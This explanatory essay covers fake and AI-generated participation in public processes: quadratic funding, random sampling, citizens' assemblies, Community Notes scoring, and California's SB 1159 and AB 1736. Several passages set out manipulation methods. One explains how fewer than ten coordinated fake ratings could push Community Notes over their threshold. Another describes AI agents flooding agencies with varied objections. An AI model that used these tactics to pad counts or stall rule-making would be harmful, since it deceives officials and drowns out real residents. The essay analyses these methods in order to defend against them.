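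When Joel_m and umarkhaneth simulated attacks on data from a past round, 1,000 fake accounts raised a project's share of the money by at most 0.2 percentage points. They warn that they did not try every strategy, and someone could use AI agents to give each account a different donation history. One organiser also told Miller and colleagues that, under the new formula, donors who independently chose the same good projects lost influence because they looked alike. Still, all eight organisers they interviewed thought it distributed money better than the old formula, which six of them had criticised for favouring popular projects. Miller and colleagues designed the new formula, so they are not neutral judges, but organisers used it at least in part in 32 of 38 rounds.

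Later rounds still combined it with other defences. In October 2025, Giveth (2025) ran two rounds in which donors needed a minimum identity score and had to give more than $1. The larger round offered $200,000 in matching funds to projects that had raised $29,739 from 1,028 donors, or almost $7 for each dollar donated. That ratio is a strong incentive to fake support, and the identity score was still necessary. In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing the rounds with campaigns for selected projects, out of concern that a general programme was losing its relevance.

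### Asking people at random

An institution can keep uninvited responses from counting by choosing whom to ask. If it draws names at random from a population register, someone who sends it 20,000 emails gains nothing. Even false entries on the register have little effect. If 1,000 of a million names are invented, a random sample of 1,000 will include one of them on average.

For a margin of error of three percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a poll needs

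1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,068

answers, almost regardless of the size of the population. The air quality board in southern California could have learned more about its 17 million residents from 1,068 random interviews than from all the emails it received. But a poll of this size can't settle a close contest. If 51 percent of the sample support a proposal, the true figure could be anything from 48 to 54.

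The bigger difficulty is that most people don't answer. If only 3 percent reply, as happened when the air board's staff wrote to the supposed senders, the pollster has to contact 35,600 people to get 1,068 answers. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. If a population is evenly divided, but 4 percent of supporters and 2 percent of opponents reply, the poll will show 67 percent support. Contacting more people would reduce the poll's margin of error without correcting this bias.

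The problem is worse for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss an issue and recommend policies, because taking part requires several days. Assemblies have discussed drug policy for Ireland, climate policy for the Netherlands, and food waste for the European Commission. Organisers invite a large random group by post, then hold a second draw among those who volunteer. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that the volunteers usually differ from the population in background and ideology.

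Organisers can correct part of this imbalance. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues estimate how likely different kinds of people are to volunteer, then favour those from reluctant groups in the second draw. If retired graduates are four times as likely to volunteer as young people without degrees, each young volunteer should have about four times a retired graduate's chance of selection. This corrects only for traits that organisers can measure, so young people who volunteer may still care more about politics than those who don't. Unequal chances also give volunteers a reason to falsely claim traits that improve their odds.

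Random selection depends on a good list, and not every country has one. Britain and the United States have no population register, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), though organisers can draw postal addresses instead. Some municipalities with registers refuse, for privacy reasons, to let organisers invite more than about a tenth of their residents. Copies can't get themselves invited, but a person who receives an online questionnaire can have an AI agent fill it in, a problem that assemblies avoid by meeting in person.

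Everyone on the list is equally likely to be asked, whether they are professional campaigners or people who would never write to an agency. People with intense opinions lose the most, because they can't volunteer. A shopkeeper who would be bankrupted by a rule has the same tiny chance of selection as someone who has never thought about the rule. This is a good reason to keep a public comment period alongside a poll.

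### Counting arguments

US agencies already have to answer the arguments in public comments and may ignore repetition. An agency could do this more openly by grouping comments that make the same point, publishing one summary of each group, and not reporting how many comments it contains. A thousand copies of a letter would then have the same effect as one. The agency would keep the useful information in the comments, and a resident with a good objection would have as much influence as an industry with a large budget.

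However, AI agents can also produce different arguments. At the prices given earlier, 5,000 comments with different objections would cost about $1.25 to write, and officials would have to read them all. Many would make the same few points, and software could help group them, but someone who wanted to cause delay could ask the agents for obscure points nobody else had raised. If the agency overlooks one that matters, opponents can use the omission in court. A flood of arguments therefore favours people who want to stop a rule over those who want it adopted, even if most of the arguments are bad.

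An agency could limit the length of comments, or require evidence for each new factual claim before answering it in detail. Both rules would also burden people who know something important but can't write a technical submission. Free AI help with writing would reduce that burden, but the agency would have more submissions to read.

Repetition sometimes contains information too. If one resident reports that a new road has flooded their cellar, the cause may be a broken pipe, but if 200 residents of the same street report it, the road is probably to blame. An agency loses that evidence if it treats the 200 letters as one argument. To count them, it has to find out whether the residents exist, which it could do by visiting some of the cellars. Identity matters much less when a comment makes a legal or technical argument, because anyone can check the reasoning without knowing who wrote it.

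### Agreement across divides

Another approach gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. The social network X uses it for Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it only if people with different outlooks rate it helpful. Meta, Google and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

The software learns each rater's outlook from past ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula it uses to predict a rating:

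rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's outlook × note's slant).

The software picks the values that best fit all the ratings while keeping the values small. In practice, outlook is a single number that usually corresponds to a position between left and right. A note needs a quality score above 0.40.

A simplified example shows why more ratings from one side do little to raise a note's score. Suppose left-wing raters have an outlook of −1 and right-wing raters +1. If 90 left-wing raters call a note helpful and ten right-wing raters do not, 90 percent of all raters approve. The software attributes the split between the sides to the note's slant and estimates that a rater with an outlook of 0 would approve half the time. Another 900 favorable ratings from the left would raise overall approval to 99 percent without changing that estimate. A note that 70 percent of each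 side found helpful would score higher.

This method is vulnerable because it judges an account's outlook only by how the account has rated other notes. In the example, ten fake accounts with right-wing records could rate the first note helpful and raise its estimated approval in the middle from 50 to 75 percent, which 900 left-wing accounts could not do. Using past data from X, Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift as many as 10.7 percent of the notes with below-average scores over the threshold. They estimated the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to register the accounts.

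That calculation covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which makes it harder to reuse false accounts. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X added another defence because of the study. It now recalculates each score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Random selection adds protection that the scoring formula lacks, because if X asked a random 1 percent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

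Padders can also block notes they dislike. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the software on simulated ratings. Once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, the system published no helpful notes, even though these raters did not coordinate. The real platform published only 8.3 percent of notes submitted up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

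The system tends to publish nothing when the result is uncertain. That may be acceptable for a label on a social media post, but a legislature that worked the same way would let a determined minority block almost anything. Approval from the smaller side can also count for more than approval from the larger one. An agency might still use the method to find proposals that both gas companies and environmental groups could accept. It would first need a record of how each participant had judged other proposals, but most people who comment on a regulation do so only once.

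## Can the law keep AI agents out of the count?

Institutions can ask legislators to define who counts as a participant instead of changing what they count. California's legislature did this in SB 1159, a bill by state senator Christopher Cabaldon. Both houses passed it with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet seen how it works.

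### What SB 1159 changes

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), amends seven laws that let the public watch and address government. They cover public agency and legislative records, state and local government meetings, rule-making, environmental reviews and coastal development. In all seven, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" now exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots, so an agency doesn't have to answer an AI agent's records request or give it a turn to speak.

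Under a separate clause, nobody may "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent that a natural person" took part in dealings with any government agency. The clause sets no penalty and names no enforcer. It still fills a gap, because California's 2018 law against deceptive bots covers only sales and votes in elections, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

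People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, including as assistive technology for a disability, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

In the bill's findings, legislators declared that open-government laws assume participants with consciousness, moral agency and judgement, which AI systems lack "regardless of their sophistication". Philosophers dispute that claim, at least about future systems. The reason also does not fit the rule, because companies are not conscious either, yet they remain persons under the amended laws that define "person". The legislators' practical reason, that agents can send far more comments and requests than officials can process, is stronger.

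Keeping companies as persons probably doesn't help padders much, because if registering a company cost $100, 2,001 extra voices would cost about $200,000. A harder case is a company whose AI agent writes and sends a letter in the company's name. The exception for using AI protects only natural persons, and the text doesn't make clear whether such a letter comes from the company, which is a person, or from the agent, which is not.

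### How would an official know?

SB 1159 allows agencies to check for AI with a "disclosure verification tool", but it doesn't require anyone to prove they are human. An earlier California law requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to provide this software free. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes these tools as detecting audio, images and video from the provider's own systems. That could help a clerk who suspects that a witness on a video call is synthetic. But the description doesn't include text, and the campaigns that alarmed legislators consisted of emails.

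For emails, officials have to rely on their own enquiries, such as telephoning the sender, and a mistake carries legal risk. At a hearing in March, Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked whether a city that mistook a resident for a bot might violate that person's right to free speech. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), Cabaldon agreed that there was a risk. He said he would look at a safe harbour for cities and at remedies for people they overlooked, but the signed law contains neither.

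Suppose 2,000 residents and 20,000 bots write to a city, and officials classify 99 percent of each group correctly. They would discard letters from 20 residents and accept 200 from bots. That would be much better than counting everything, but any of the 20 residents could sue, while accepting a bot's letter only takes the city some reading time. Cabaldon, a former mayor, predicted that "city attorneys will be very, very, very conservative" (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If he is right, most cities will keep accepting doubtful letters.

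The Assembly committee's staff wrote that no California agency treated AI systems as persons before the bill, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have."

The clearest effect may be on requests for public records, which officials must process whether or not anyone counts them. An agency normally has ten days to decide whether it must release the records. If an agent filed 100 requests a day and the agency used all ten days for each, the agency would have 1,000 open at once. Opponents of the bill said that agencies can already ask people to narrow burdensome requests. That works for a single enormous request but helps less when the burden comes from many small ones.

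### How much human direction is enough?

At an Assembly hearing in June, member Carl DeMaio described an advocacy group whose website uses AI to write a letter that a supporter then reviews and agrees to send. Cabaldon replied that the bill would not affect this. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said that any human action was enough, even one that took a second and little thought, and that a person could direct the engagement "in the most remote way possible".

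On that reading, the exclusion would apply to almost nothing, because nearly every agent has an owner who started it. Two months earlier, Cabaldon had described a broader exclusion, using the example of someone who tells an agent to "take care of my day" and has no idea what it then does. If the agent started generating comments by itself, he said, that would be the problem the bill was meant to address. The British planning service that objects to housing projects on a user's behalf is an intermediate case, because the user chooses the opinion but may never see the objections.

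The limit on volume causes more confusion. Cabaldon told DeMaio that the bill would not apply to even a very cumbersome records request if a person had consented to it, but the signed text protects only requests made in ordinary volumes. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for free speech and open government, gave the example of reporters who send requests to many agencies to find out how common a practice is. Sending 400 requests in a morning is unusual for most people but might be routine for an investigative reporter.

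It is also unclear what happens to someone who exceeds the limit. The exception appears in sections that define "person" but forbid nothing, and someone who sends 1,000 letters is still a natural person. A court might decide that the excess letters came from the agent, or that the limit has no effect.

### Fraud, anonymity and free speech

Oakland Privacy, a privacy and civil rights coalition, argued that legislators had chosen the wrong target. Its representative, Tracy Rosenberg, pointed out that the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 came before generative AI, and asked for a bill against all fraudulent comments. Cabaldon replied that banning fraud would not be enough, because an autonomous agent can send comments without impersonating any real person.

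Rosenberg's argument is stronger for the South Coast email campaign, which supporters of the bill cited most. They told legislators that AI had generated the emails, but CiviClick denies this. If CiviClick is right, the new ban on false representation would not have applied, even if somebody had forged every name.

Opponents also feared that officials would use the law as a pretext for dismissing speech they disliked. Oakland Privacy wrote that Californians should not have to worry about a government that answers unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI". The First Amendment Coalition expected officials to interrogate people about whether they had used AI, which might discourage some from taking part. The Brown Act, which governs local meetings, lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. SB 1159 doesn't appear to change this, since a real person who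 comments under an alias has not falsely claimed that a human took part. But someone who wants to stay anonymous has few ways to show a suspicious official that they are not a bot.

Some local-government supporters proposed making commenters declare, under penalty of perjury, that they were human. Cabaldon rejected the proposal because he did not want to create more friction for people, and DeMaio doubted that such a rule would survive in the Supreme Court. The court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission in 1995. But in Doe v. Reed in 2010, it held that states may generally disclose who signed a referendum petition. A signature helps to force a public vote, so a state has more reason to check it than a leaflet. A public comment is legally closer to a leaflet, because the number of comments has no formal effect.

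By June, Rosenberg said that amendments had largely resolved Oakland Privacy's concerns about privacy. She still opposed the bill, partly because software that detects AI text is unreliable, as students falsely accused of plagiarism had found.

She had also argued that local bodies can cope with a flood of speakers by shortening each turn or ending public comment after half an hour. Cabaldon replied that these limits silence real people too. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 synthetic speakers would take more than eight hours. If a council instead stopped after half an hour, it would hear 60 speakers. With 50 residents waiting among the 1,000 in random order, only about three of them would get a turn.

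Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, accepts that nobody has solved verification but thinks the law's statement of principle still matters, because democratic legitimacy depends on participation by citizens. A clear rule helps when an agent openly identifies itself or officials can prove what it is, but it won't deter someone who uses human names to pad the count with agents.

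### A ban that doesn't depend on AI

California also tightened an older law that applies regardless of how someone writes a message. The Political Reform Act, which voters approved in 1974, barred lobbyists from creating a false appearance of public support or opposition, and from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person or of a real person who had not consented. Legislators extended both bans to lobbying firms in 1985. AB 1736, which the governor signed in July 2026, extends them to organisations that employ lobbyists or hire lobbying firms. A violation is a misdemeanour, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026).

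The act covers lobbying of the legislature and state agencies, but not of local government. An air district is a regional body, so AB 1736 probably would not have applied to the South Coast emails either. The table shows how the two new laws would apply to some invented campaigns.

| Campaign | SB 1159's ban on false representation | AB 1736 |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant has an AI agent forge residents' letters to a city council | Applies | Doesn't apply, because the target is local |
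| A trade group with its own lobbyist forges letters to a state agency from a fixed template | Doesn't apply, because no AI is involved | Applies |
| A student working alone writes a simple script that sends a state agency comments from invented people | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because the student is not a lobbyist and employs none |
| A company has AI write letters that real people then approve | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

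The third campaign resembles the one that produced 7.7 million fake comments in 2017. Other laws might cover it, such as those against submitting false documents to public agencies.

Officials have hardly ever enforced the older ban. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736 (Pellerin)* (2026) reports that the state's political ethics regulator has a record of only one case. In 2012 a lobbying firm and a lobbyist received a $2,000 fine for a message sent on behalf of a coalition that did not exist. Committee staff also knew of no evidence that false comments on state legislation or rules were a widespread problem in California. Either such fraud is rare there, or few people have looked for it.

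### Federal advice and European checks

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies but cannot bind them, published a recommendation that distinguishes three things SB 1159's supporters often treated as one: mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments falsely attributed to people who did not send them. A single comment can be all three, but only false attribution necessarily deceives the agency about who is commenting. The Conference advised agencies to let people whose names were misused ask to have the comment, or their name on it, removed, but this does not address comments from invented people.

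The Conference returned to the subject in October 2026 with its request for information. The Comment Integrity and Management Act, which is in the House, will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Under the European Union's rules for citizens' initiatives, a signature that doesn't match government records is invalid whether a person or a program entered it, so officials don't have to determine whether AI was involved. However, signers can't remain anonymous to the government, and the method requires a list of eligible people, which a US comment period lacks.

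### Making forged letters expensive

A penalty deters padding only if it raises the price of each fake voice, and a single fine for a whole campaign barely does that. The $2,000 fine of 2012, spread over 20,000 forged emails, would come to 10 cents each. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected fine would be one cent per email, and even less in a larger campaign. At the same odds, a fine of $100 for each forged email would add an expected $10 per email, or $200,000 for the campaign.

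Proving forgery is easier than measuring how common it is. If a tenth of the names on a campaign's letters are forged, investigators who get answers from 30 randomly chosen senders have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one forgery. They could then demand the campaign's records of consent. AB 1736 permits messages that people have consented to, but it doesn't define consent or require anyone to record it. The company behind the North Carolina pipeline could therefore argue that people who opted in to messages about energy in general had consented to a particular letter.

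A useful record would show the exact text each person approved, when they approved it and how to contact them. The campaign could keep these records and show officials only a random sample, so that the government would not acquire a list of everyone who supported a cause. A small residents' group could meet this requirement by saving its emails. A dishonest contractor could fabricate the records, as some did in 2017, but investigators would have a good chance of discovering this if they obtained the sampled people's addresses independently and contacted them.

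Investigators also need to be able to pursue whoever paid for the letters. SB 1159 prohibits only knowing deception, and a client who buys letters from a contractor can avoid finding out how the contractor got the names. New York's investigators faced this problem with the broadband companies. Legislators could make clients responsible for checking a sample of the letters they pay for. Senator Roger Niello raised the possibility in March that a contractor might be abroad. The clients' responsibility would matter even more then, because a California court could still fine a client in California.

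The Sierra Club's Gabriela Fazio warned legislators that autonomous agents may soon flood an agency with comments without any consulting firm, contract or paper trail. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing and the accounts, but tracing those payments could take longer than the comment period. Even in the South Coast case, which had a known consultant, the funder remains unknown. Neither of California's new laws requires the organiser of a letter-writing campaign to tell a local agency who paid for it.
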